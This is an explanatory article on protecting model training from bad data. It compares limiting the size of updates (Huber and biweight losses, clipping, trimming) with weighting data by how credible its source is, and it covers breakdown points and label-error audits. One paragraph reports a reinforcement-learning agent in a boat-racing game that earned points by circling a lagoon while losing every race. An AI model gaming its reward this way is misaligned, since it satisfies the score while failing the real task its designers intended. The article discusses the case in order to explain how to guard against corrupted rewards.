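# Limiting the size of training updates versus judging whether the data can be trusted

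## Background: how bad data move a model, and two ways to respond

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output agrees with a set of examples. The examples come from people, sensors, websites and organisations, and some are wrong. Someone who still has to train on them can guard against the errors in two ways. One is to limit how far any single example can move the model. The other is to judge whether the example or its source can be trusted, and to weight the example accordingly. The two are easy to confuse because they can look almost identical in a training program.

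### Loss, gradient and update

The simplest model has one parameter. Suppose a trainer is estimating some quantity, holds a current estimate θ, and receives a report y. A *loss* is a function that scores how badly θ fits y. The usual choice is half the squared error, ½(θ − y)². The *gradient* is the direction and rate at which the loss changes with θ, here θ − y. Since the trainer wants a smaller loss, θ steps the opposite way:

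new θ = θ + α(y − θ)

The change α(y − θ) is the *update*, and α, the learning rate, is a small positive number that the trainer chooses. Ma and Ng (2026) derive this rule in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, the text of Stanford's machine-learning course, and point out that the size of the update is proportional to the error. With α = 0.1 and θ = 10, a report of 11 moves the estimate by 0.1 and a report of 60 moves it by 5, whether or not the reports are true.

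Over many reports, the estimate settles where the pulls cancel. Under squared error, this is the mean, where the errors above and below θ sum to zero. Under absolute error, |θ − y|, every report pulls with the same strength at any distance, so the pulls cancel at the median, where as many reports lie above θ as below it. The loss therefore determines how strongly a report pulls at each distance. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) treats a whole class of estimators this way. It takes the derivative of the loss as each data point's pull, and the estimate is the value at which the pulls sum to zero.

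Most models also have inputs. Ma and Ng's running example predicts the price of a house in Portland, Oregon, from its living area x, using a straight line. The update to the slope of that line is

α × (reported price − predicted price) × x

so the pull is the error times the input. If two houses each carry a price that is wrong by $50,000, and one has 3,000 square feet and the other 1,416, the larger house pulls the slope about 2.1 times as hard. A point with an extreme input can dominate a fit for this reason. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of how single examples change a model, illustrate it with data that lie along the line y = 2x, plus one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2, where the line would give 10. A least-squares fit to all the points (the line with the smallest total squared error) swings almost at right angles to the true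 line and predicts every point badly. A neural network has many more parameters, but under squared error the pull on each of them still has this form: the error, times the rate at which the output changes with that parameter.

One justification for minimising squared error rests on assumptions that bad data can violate, individually or together. Ma and Ng assume that each reported value equals the model's prediction plus an error, and that the errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with mean zero and the same variance for every example. Under these assumptions, the parameters that make the observed data most probable are those that minimise the squared error.

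### Kinds of bad data

*Random error* is the kind the assumption allows for. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines it as the component of error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, with an average generally assumed to be zero. Its effect on the mean shrinks as data accumulate. If single reports have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of a hundred independent reports has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean of ten thousand, 0.01.

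*Systematic error* is the rest of the measurement error, the part that goes in the same direction each time. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, the average of ten thousand readings is still two degrees high, and the extra readings only increase confidence in the wrong temperature. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for agents that learn from rewards. According to the paper, most reinforcement-learning methods tolerate a noisy reward, but a corrupt one is harder to handle because it may not be an unbiased estimate of the true reward. One of its examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that found it could score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Each lap earned a high score, so more laps could not correct the error in the reward.

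An *outlier* is an unusual value, which may or may not be wrong. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines an outlier as an observation at "an abnormal distance from other values" in a random sample, and leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. Hammoudeh and Lowd list several causes of anomalous examples: measurement error, labelling mistakes by people or software, a change in the population the data describe, and genuine but rare cases from the tail of the distribution. A trainer who discards these rare cases loses accurate information.

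In *poisoning*, an attacker plants examples to change what the model learns, often to control its output on particular inputs. The attacker chooses the size of the error, so a poisoned example need not be an outlier.

Finally, error may be *confined to certain sources*. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading there. They model this with a function that turns the true reward into the observed one separately for each state. In the shower every reward becomes 1, and in an unaffected state the reward stays the same. Someone who knows which readings came from the shower can set them aside, but this is much harder with only the list of readings, since a reading of 1 may also be correct. This category overlaps with the others, because a careless source makes large random errors, a miscalibrated one makes systematic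 errors, and a hostile one may be poisoning the data.

### The breakdown point

The standard statistical measure of how much bad data an estimate can withstand is its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far off. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber later gave a version for finite samples, which Davies and Gather (2007) restate in *The Breakdown Point*. In that version, the breakdown point is k/n, where n is the number of values in the sample and k is the smallest number of them that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can move the estimate without limit.

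For the mean, k is 1. In a sample of a hundred, raising one value by 1,000 raises the mean by 10, and raising it by a million raises the mean by 10,000. The breakdown point is 1/100, and it falls towards zero as the sample grows. For the median of a hundred values, k is 50. The median lies halfway between the 50th and 51st values in order of size. If an adversary sends 49 values off towards infinity, both of those middle values still belong to the original data; with the fiftieth replacement one of them does not, and the median goes with it. (Some texts count the largest share that an estimate survives instead. Under that convention, which the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use, the mean scores 0 and the median of a hundred values 49/100.)

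Davies and Gather show that one half is also the maximum for any estimator that shifts along with the data, as any sensible estimate of a typical value should. This is because if someone moves fifty of a hundred values a million units to the right, the result is two clusters of fifty. It is impossible to tell from the values alone which cluster is the original, though a trainer who knows where each value came from may be able to.

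A high breakdown point is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it only limits an adversary's ability to move an estimate arbitrarily far. The median of the five reports 9.1, 9.6, 10.0, 10.5 and 11.2 is 10.0, and an adversary must change three of them to move it without limit. But replacing the 9.1 with 12, which looks quite ordinary, moves the median to 10.5. Ke and Avella Medina call the classical breakdown point pessimistic because it considers only total failure in the worst case. Their measure instead counts how many observations someone must change to move a statistic by a set amount, which is one for a shift of 0.5 in this example. That measure is more useful to a trainer who cares about errors of ordinary size.

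### Ten suppliers

A small example is enough to compare the methods. Ten suppliers each send ten reports of the same quantity, whose true value is 10. Each report has an independent random error with standard deviation 1. The trainer does not know the true value and fits a single parameter θ to the hundred reports. Each report includes its supplier's name, which the trainer may use or ignore.

### How far to move, and whether to believe

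The trainer must decide how far each report should move θ and whether to believe it. A *damping method* limits how far an example can move the model, based on the size of the example's error or gradient. A *credibility method* weights an example using evidence about whether the example, or its source, is right. For example, the trainer might compare one supplier's reports with those of the other nine, or check them against a few verified values.

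Both kinds of method can act at the same point in training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, who argue that stable learning can still end in confident error, place a weight w between 0 and 1 in front of the gradient:

new θ = θ − α × w × gradient

Damping also fits this form. Suppose θ is 10, α is 0.1, and a report of 60 arrives, so the gradient has length 50. Without damping, the estimate would move by 5. A trainer might use *gradient clipping*, which shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold down to that threshold. With a threshold of 2, clipping in effect applies w = 2/50 = 0.04, and the estimate moves by 0.2. Another trainer might not clip, but might find out that this supplier invents most of its figures and give everything it sends a weight of 0.04. The report of 60 would again move the estimate by 0.2.

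The arithmetic is the same, but the weight is based on different evidence, so the two methods give different results once the reports change. If the distrusted supplier next sends 10.5, clipping gives the report full weight because the error is small, while the weight based on the supplier's record is still 0.04. If the quantity itself jumped to 60 and a reliable supplier reported the jump, clipping would limit the first update to 0.2, while weighting by the supplier's record would allow the full update.

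The Gaussian argument for squared error also gives a simple way to weight suppliers by credibility. If the variance differs between suppliers, the same derivation shows that each report's loss should be divided by its supplier's variance. A supplier with a standard deviation of 2 then gets a quarter of the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1. This reduces the influence of careless suppliers, but not of a supplier whose reports are all wrong in the same way.

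The size of an error can be evidence of whether a report is true. In the ten-supplier example, a trainer who already had a good estimate, and knew that honest reports scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of 1, would be right to disbelieve a report of 60. But this inference depends on an assumption about what honest data look like. When false reports are close to the true ones, or true reports are far from the estimate, the size of the error is no longer a guide, and a credibility method needs other evidence.

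*Trimming* leaves out the examples that fit worst or lie furthest out. It is the case most likely to cause confusion, because setting an example's weight w to zero looks like disbelieving it. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) gives the effect on the breakdown point. For linear regression with squared error, the breakdown point is 1/n. Minimising a trimmed loss, which counts only the h smallest errors, raises it to (n − h + 1)/n. With 100 examples and h = 80, that is 21/100, because the loss can leave out 20 wild values but must count at least one if there are 21.

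Trimming, though, rejects examples based on their fit, so it belongs with the damping methods. Fit is also an imperfect way to find outliers. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that early statisticians took the most likely outlier to be the point with the largest gap between reported and fitted value. That is correct if bad points come from a normal distribution with a shifted mean, but Cook and Weisberg proved in 1982 that under other assumptions, such as a change in variance, the most likely outlier may be a different point. And if all ten suppliers were honest, trimming at h = 80 would still discard twenty good reports.

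## Finding out what kind of error the data contain

The right protection depends on whether the errors are random, point in one direction, or come from a few sources. A trainer can learn much of this before choosing a method. Some checks need a person to establish the true answers for a sample of examples. Comparing repeated labels and plotting losses work without those answers, but they miss more.

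### Verifying a random sample

The trainer draws examples at random, finds the true answer for each, and counts the wrong labels. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 10%, 29 checks give about a 95% chance. At an error rate of 1%, the same chance requires 299 checks.

Finding one error is much easier than estimating the error rate. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of checks. If the true rate is near 10%, two standard errors are about 6 percentage points with 100 checks and 2 with 900.

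The sample has to be random. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark of questions about long documents, looked for errors among questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This finds errors efficiently but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't measure the overall error rate.

The person checking also needs to know what counts as an error. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. The original release did not define the categories, so they wrote criteria after reading 16,000 documents, and seven volunteers then checked all 400,000 over about two years. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong: 5.2% of the documents fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate in the training portion, excluding documents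 that fitted several categories, was 9.0%, while an earlier estimate from a sample of 16,000 was 8.1%. The gap is larger than sampling error explains. Larson and Leach suggest it arose partly because people notice some errors only after seeing many documents of the same kind.

Hand checks reveal the overall error rate and the common types of error. They miss errors that the checker shares, as when the supplier's and the checker's thermometers both read two degrees high. They are also poor at finding poisoning. If an attacker has planted one example in a thousand, 29 checks have about a 3% chance of drawing a planted example, and even then the checker may see nothing wrong with it.

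### Comparing error rates by source

An overall error rate of 10% could mean that each of ten suppliers is wrong a tenth of the time, or that one supplier invents everything. To tell these apart, the trainer needs a random sample from each supplier. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of checks per source is roughly

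n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 20% one takes about 200 checks of each source. Twenty-nine of each would be far too few, because the trainer would expect about three errors from one source and six from the other, and chance alone often produces a gap like that. Distinguishing 10% from 12% takes about 3,800 checks of each source. Comparing ten suppliers with one another also involves 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ "significantly" by chance. Any suspicion is therefore worth confirming on a fresh sample.

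When the reports are numbers, the trainer should also record the sign of each error. A supplier whose errors average out to zero is careless, and one whose errors are nearly all close to +2 is miscalibrated, though both might have the same error rate.

The same person should check both sources, preferably without knowing which is which, because checkers can differ as much as sources do. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimated error rates for datasets in which people or models judged which of two chatbot answers is better. The estimates range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), however, a language model acting as judge flagged only 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs from the HH-RLHF test set as faulty. When two more models judged the same pairs, any two of the three models agreed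 on only 60–68% of them. When judges disagree this much, an apparent difference between two datasets may only reflect a difference between their judges. Comparing sources also cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

### Tabulating given labels against true ones

Once the trainer has true answers for enough examples, a table of given against true labels shows which way the errors go. In *symmetric* noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. In *asymmetric* noise, certain classes turn into certain others. These are the largest corrections for three of the categories that Larson and Leach relabelled:

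| Given label | True label | Documents | Errors in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter | memo | 3,253 | 92 |
| invoice | budget | 1,846 | 1,499 |
| scientific publication | news article | 548 | 544 |

Only the first error runs mostly one way. Memos have been mislabeled as letters, but hardly any letters have been mislabeled as memos, so a model trained on these labels will call too many documents letters. Publications and news articles have been mislabeled as each other in nearly equal numbers, which blurs the boundary between them but leaves the size of each category about right.

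Such a table averages over all the items in a class, so it cannot show whether the errors fall on particular kinds of items, such as memos with a letterhead, or at random. It also cannot represent documents that fit no category, which were the most common kind of error in this collection.

### Estimating the table with a model

*Confident learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates this table without knowing the true labels. It starts with predicted class probabilities for each example, from a model that did not train on that example. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives to that class over all the examples carrying its label. An example with label i counts as truly belonging to class j if its predicted probability for j reaches the threshold for j. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts toward the most probable of those classes. Finally,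 the method rescales the counts to match the number of examples with each label.

Suppose the model assigns an average fox probability of 90% to images labelled "fox", and an average wolf probability of 60% to images labelled "wolf". An image labelled "fox" with a 65% wolf probability counts as a mislabelled wolf because it exceeds the wolf average, but an image labelled "wolf" with a 65% fox probability does not count as a mislabelled fox because it falls well below the fox average.

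Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the method to audit ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They showed each flagged example (or a sample, for two very large sets) to five crowdworkers, and counted an error if fewer than three agreed with the given label. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average across the datasets. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10% for QuickDraw (sketches).

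These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples the method had not flagged. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the audit confirmed errors in 5.8% of the 50,000 validation images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all of those images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Even this figure depends on the relabelling. Guo (2026) compared that relabelling with an earlier one in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

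Confident learning does worst when the errors are systematic. Larson and Leach ran it on the test portion of their document collection, where the full review had found 11.8% of labels wrong or doubtful. Across eleven models, the method estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% of labels were wrong, and it flagged between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels. It caught the fewest when it used the most accurate model. The models had learned from labels with the same errors, so they confidently predicted "letter" for many memos, which matched the wrong label.

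Other detectors that rely on predictions can do much better. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compares the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, and flags a question if stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to be marked wrong on it. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. This probably works because most of the models did not learn the task from the benchmark's own labels, though the method would still miss a mistake that strong models share with the answer key.

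### Comparing repeated labels of the same item

If several people label the same item, their disagreements reveal careless errors and ambiguous items. Researchers can also use agreement to estimate how reliable each labeller is. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected labels from three different crowdworkers for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Single labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%.

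Their figures also show that voting over repeated labels does not reveal an error when all the labels agree on it. All three labels agreed for 60.27% of images and were all right for 59.79%. The difference of 0.48 percentage points is about 240 images on which three people independently gave the same wrong label. If errors fell at random on images and classes, we would expect about three such images. The workers may have been right and the official label wrong on some of the 240, but random slips cannot explain most of them.

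Wei and colleagues tested whether human labeling errors depend on the image. They divided each true class into five clusters of similar-looking images and measured how often each cluster received each wrong label. For comparison, they generated artificial errors with the same overall rate of each wrong label in each true class. The human error rates differed between clusters far more than expected by chance (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). This contradicts confident learning's assumption that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class.

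Labels from copies of one model are weaker evidence than labels from different people, because the copies may all make the same mistake. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an auditing agent reviewed 1,047 medical calculations, and at least four flagged the reference answer as suspicious in 26.6% of cases. Physicians then adjudicated to guard against shared mistakes.

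### Plotting losses and gradient lengths

The easiest check is to plot the loss of every example, preferably under a model that did not train on it, and look at the largest values. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet validation images that all of 66 classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Ranking images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the label worked about as well. A very bad fit is therefore evidence of a wrong label. However, the other 39% of the images that every classifier got wrong were correctly labelled, and often showed several objects. A trainer who deleted every image in that group would lose these too.

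This group contained only about a fifth of the wrong labels (0.61 × 3.8 / 11.1), because it included just 3.8% of all images. At least one classifier agreed with each of the other wrong labels.

In a model like the house-price line, the gradient grows with the input as well as the error, so an example with an ordinary loss and a very long gradient may have an extreme input, possibly a mistyped one. Marking each point with its source will also show whether one supplier accounts for most of the long gradients. Neither plot will reveal a supplier whose reports are all slightly too high, or a poisoned example that fits well.

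### Trying a method on errors of a known kind

Before relying on a method, the trainer can test it by deliberately corrupting examples with verified answers. In one version of the data, a set share of labels changes at random to any other class. In another, labels change in only one direction, such as from memo to letter. A third has a bias that covers whole sources, for instance adding 2 to every report from one, three or five of the ten suppliers. The trainer should train models on each version at several corruption rates, say 0%, 10%, 20% and 40%, with and without the method, and score every model on verified examples left uncorrupted.

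The run with 0% label errors shows how much accuracy the method loses when the labels are correct. In trials by Wei and colleagues, Co-teaching+, which trains two networks and favours low-loss examples, raised accuracy from 55.5% to 57.9% on human-labelled CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes, with 40% of labels wrong). With clean labels, it lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 71.0%. A trainer who is unsure whether the data contain many errors needs both results to decide whether to use the method.

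Testing a method only on randomly flipped labels makes it look better than it is. On the version of CIFAR-10 with the most human errors, Wei and colleagues found that ordinary training scored 9 points higher when those errors were replaced with artificial flips that confused the same classes at the same rates. Recent trials use a wider range of errors. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) covers symmetric, asymmetric, image-dependent and human errors, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) generates image-dependent errors for such tests. But neither includes a bias confined to certain sources, so a trainer who suspects one has to add it to the tests.

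Accuracy can also be too coarse a measure. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score chatbot answers. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of the training pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points but measurably narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. With half the pairs swapped, the scores increasingly followed answer length.

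### Why the validation data must be clean

Trainers usually choose between methods, and set thresholds, by scoring each option on *validation data* held back from training. If these data come from the same suspect sources, the wrong option may score best. If three of the ten suppliers report 2 units too high, for example, the average of all reports is about 10.6. On held-back reports from the same suppliers, an estimate of 10.6 has an expected squared error of 1.84, compared with 2.2 for the true value of 10. The trainer would therefore reject a method that found the true value, and would pick whichever clipping threshold brought the estimate closest to 10.6.

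Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, report a case in which 40% of both training and validation labels had image-dependent errors. On the noisy validation labels, one classifier scored 46.5% and a second scored 45.9%, but on clean labels the second did better, with 69.9% against 65.8%. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) reports that choosing a model by noisy labels lowered accuracy by between 1 and 16 points across 18 collections of models.

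There is also a reasonable case for using noisy validation data. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing a model, and *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) uses one to decide when to stop training. Under symmetric noise, the more accurate model still has the higher expected score. With ten classes and 40% of labels flipped at random, a model with true accuracy A has an expected score of 0.6A + 0.044(1 − A), so true accuracies of 80% and 70% become 49% and 43%. This requires the label errors to be unrelated to the models' own mistakes. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, accept the theoretical result but warn that noisy validation can mislead when errors are systematic or when there are too few examples to average them out.

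Large models make the problem worse, because they are better at learning systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues audited test sets and found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of ImageNet models at the existing error rate. But if the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6%, the small ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

The safest course is to put some of the checking effort into a clean validation set. Telling apart the two classifiers in Bernhardt and colleagues' case would take about 2,000 verified examples for each, by the formula for comparing two sources, and usually fewer if both are scored on the same examples. Each method also needs to be tuned separately before the comparison. On one collection of news articles, Herde and colleagues found that one method ranked ninth at its default settings but first after they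 had tuned every method on clean data.

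## Robust losses: limiting the pull of a large error

The simplest damping method is to change the loss, since the slope of the loss sets the pull of each report. A *robust loss* has a slope that stops growing, or even falls, as the error e = y − θ grows, which limits the pull of a large error.

### Four losses and their pulls

The pull of squared loss, ½e², is e, and that of absolute loss, |e|, is always 1. Absolute loss protects the estimate from wild reports but makes it less precise when the reports are good. With a hundred honest reports, the median has a standard deviation of about 0.125, compared with 0.1 for the mean, so a trainer who uses the median needs about 57% more reports for the same precision.

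*Huber loss*, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964, is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones:

½e² if |e| ≤ δ

δ|e| − ½δ² if |e| > δ

The pull of an error of size e is e up to the threshold δ and stays at δ beyond it. With δ = 2, about 95% of honest reports fall in the squared part of the loss, and the estimate from a hundred honest reports has a standard deviation of 0.101, only slightly higher than the mean's.

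*Tukey's biweight*, named after the statistician John Tukey, goes further. Its pull is

e × (1 − (e/c)²)² if |e| ≤ c, and 0 if |e| > c

The loss is (c²/6) × [1 − (1 − (e/c)²)³] for errors up to c and stays at c²/6 for larger errors. The pull grows with the error at first, peaks when the error is about 0.45c, and falls to zero at c.

| Error | Squared | Absolute | Huber, δ = 2 | Biweight, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
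| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 990 | 990 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Robotics and computer vision use several losses similar to the biweight. With truncated squared loss, min(e², c²), errors up to c have the same pull as under squared loss, and larger errors have none. With Geman–McClure loss, c²e²/(c² + e²), the pull of large errors fades towards zero as they grow but never reaches it.

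### Five mistyped reports

Suppose five of the hundred reports in the ten-supplier example read 1,000 because someone typed 10.00 without the decimal point. The other 95 average 10. The mean is then (95 × 10 + 5 × 1,000)/100 = 59.5.

The median barely moves. It rises to about 10.07, slightly above the middle of the honest reports, because the five bad reports are all at the top.

With δ = 2, the five bad reports pull the Huber estimate upwards with a combined strength of 10. The estimate rises until the honest reports pull it down equally hard. About 91 of them lie within 2 units of the estimate, and each pulls down by one more unit for every unit the estimate rises. The estimate therefore settles at about 10 + 10/91, or 10.11.

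From a good starting point, the biweight with c = 5 gives the bad reports no pull, and the honest ones put the estimate at 10.0. If training starts from the mean, 59.5, every report is more than 5 units away, so none has any pull and the estimate never moves. If training starts at 1,000, the five bad reports keep the estimate there. The usual solution is to start from the median or the Huber estimate and then switch to the biweight.

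### Setting the threshold during training

The right δ or c depends on how widely the errors on good examples vary, which the trainer may not know and which changes as the model improves. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the threshold during training. Its method alternates between training the model on the ordinary loss, with a weight on each example, and recomputing the weights from the current losses. Each weight is the slope of the robust loss at that example's current loss, close to 1 for an example that fits well and close to 0 for one that fits badly. Every few iterations, the method resets the threshold so that the average weight equals the share of examples the trainer expects to be good. The trainer still has to guess this share, but that is easier than guessing a threshold.

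Talak and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability that the example is good. This interpretation is accurate only if good examples fit the current model better than bad ones.

One of their experiments shows that a robust loss can help even when errors average out. They fitted a linear model to 1,000 points, after adding large errors with mean zero to between 0% and 90% of them. With squared loss, training reached the right answer when each update used all the data, because the added errors cancelled. When each update used a single point, training did not converge, because every outlier pushed the model away from the right answer. Robust losses made this training stable. In another experiment, they reconstructed three-dimensional scenes from photographs and recovered good images even with noise in 90% of the pixels. That noise was random, so the corrupted pixels were not consistent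 with any other scene.

They also prove that their weighting enlarges the region of parameter values in which training is guaranteed to end near the outlier-free optimum. However, they could not derive an explicit limit on the share of outliers the method can tolerate, so its breakdown point is unknown.

### Extreme inputs

In regression, limiting the pull of the error is not enough, because the input still multiplies it. Suppose a trainer fits a line through the origin to the prices of a hundred houses that average 2,000 square feet and all cost exactly $200 per square foot. Sizes are entered in thousands of square feet, so a typical entry is 2. Someone then adds a 2,000-square-foot house, correctly priced at $400,000, but enters its size as 2,000 instead of 2.

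Under absolute loss, each house pulls on the slope with a strength equal to its recorded size. The hundred correct houses pull with a combined strength of at most 200, and the mistyped one pulls the other way with 2,000. The slope falls until the line passes exactly through the bad point, at 20 cents per square foot. Huber loss does little better, because the bad point again outweighs the others ten to one and the line must pass within δ/10 of it. In both cases a single bad input ruins the fit, even though the loss is robust to an error of any amount in that one price.

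At the correct slope, the bad point's error is so large that the biweight gives it no weight. But the line through the bad point is also stable, because the houses with correct data then have errors so large that they have no influence. The result again depends on the starting point. Other remedies are to reduce the weight of extreme inputs directly or to limit the whole gradient, as gradient clipping does.

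### Symmetric losses for classification

A classifier gives each class a score, also called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The standard loss is *cross-entropy*, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. It grows without limit as p approaches zero.

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) gives a condition under which random label errors do not change which classifier is best. The condition is that the loss is *symmetric*, meaning that its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant whatever the model predicts. Mean absolute error meets this condition, but cross-entropy does not. For a classifier, mean absolute error equals 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the model gives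 the label, and because the probabilities sum to 1, the losses over all K labels sum to 2K − 2.

Suppose that a label is wrong with probability η, and that each of the K − 1 wrong classes is equally likely. If L is the loss under the true label, the losses under the other labels add up to C − L. The expected loss on the noisy label is then

(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(K − 1) = ηC/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] × L

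The first term on the right is the same for every classifier. The second is the clean loss times a constant, which is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K. Averaged over all examples, the order of classifiers by loss is therefore the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, so the same classifier has the lowest loss in both cases. With ten classes and 60% of labels flipped, the constant is 1/3, so the differences in average loss between classifiers shrink to a third of their size. At 90% the constant is zero, because the labels no longer contain any information.

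The proof assumes that every example has the same chance of a wrong label and that errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. Ghosh and colleagues relax these assumptions in two ways, each with added conditions. If some examples are more error-prone than others but the errors still spread evenly, the proof requires the best classifier to have zero loss on clean data. Otherwise, the noisy labels can produce a classifier with a higher clean loss, up to three times as high with ten classes and a maximum error rate of 60%. If errors favour certain classes, the proof again requires the best classifier to have zero clean loss, and within each class the right label must be more common than any single wrong one. A collection in which 40% of memos are labelled "letter" meets this last condition. At 55% it doesn't, and the model that minimises the absolute error confidently calls every memo a letter.

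The theorem also concerns the expected loss, as if data were unlimited. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model trained with cross-entropy would also rank the right class first. If 60% of labels were flipped uniformly to the other nine of ten classes, it would give the right class 40% and each wrong class about 7%. In practice the training set is finite, and a large network can memorise it, including every wrong label, which brings both the absolute error and the cross-entropy on that set to zero. A robust loss therefore has to work partly by making wrong labels slow to memorise.

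Experiments suggest that absolute error does this well on easy tasks. With 60% of labels flipped uniformly on MNIST, Ghosh and colleagues measured 98.0% accuracy with absolute error and 58.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, absolute error reached 53% and cross-entropy 31%, while both reached 78% on clean labels.

### Generalized cross-entropy

Absolute error has a serious drawback in that a model with many classes learns very slowly at the start of training. If p is the probability the model gives to an example's label, the example pulls on the score of that class with a strength of 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under absolute error (halved, to put the two on the same scale). When p is 0.01, these strengths are 0.99 and 0.0099. With absolute error, as with the biweight, a label that the model gives a very low probability therefore has little pull. But at the start of training on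 a hundred classes, the model gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so the correct labels have little pull too.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, measured the effect on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after seven passes through the data. Absolute error peaked at 38.3% in 2,000 passes. They proposed a compromise between the two:

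(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p, half the absolute error. Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, which they used in most of their experiments, a label the model gives a probability of 0.01 has a pull of 0.04, four times its pull under absolute error and a twenty-fifth of its pull under cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label flips, this loss reached 87.1% accuracy, versus 81.9% for cross-entropy and 67.0% for absolute error.

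Generalized cross-entropy delays memorisation but doesn't always prevent it. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* reports training curves for CIFAR-100 in which accuracy under this loss rises quickly and then stalls or falls in several of the noisy settings.

Later work has looked for losses that let models learn faster while keeping the theoretical guarantee. According to *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), the symmetry condition is so strict that symmetric losses are hard to optimise. Some researchers combine two symmetric losses, and others relax the condition. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) propose α-MAE, which mixes absolute error with a linear loss, which is the average of all the scores minus the score of the labelled class. This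 linear loss is symmetric because its values over all labels sum to zero. Its pull never fades, so a model trained with α-MAE keeps learning where one trained with absolute error stalls.

### Limiting the scores

Another approach keeps the loss and limits the scores that go into it. *LogitClip*, which Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, treats the scores for an example as a vector. If the vector is longer than a threshold τ, it shrinks the vector to length τ, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Since no score can then lie outside the range from −τ to τ, cross-entropy must lie between

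log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2τ)) and log(1 + (K − 1)e^(2τ))

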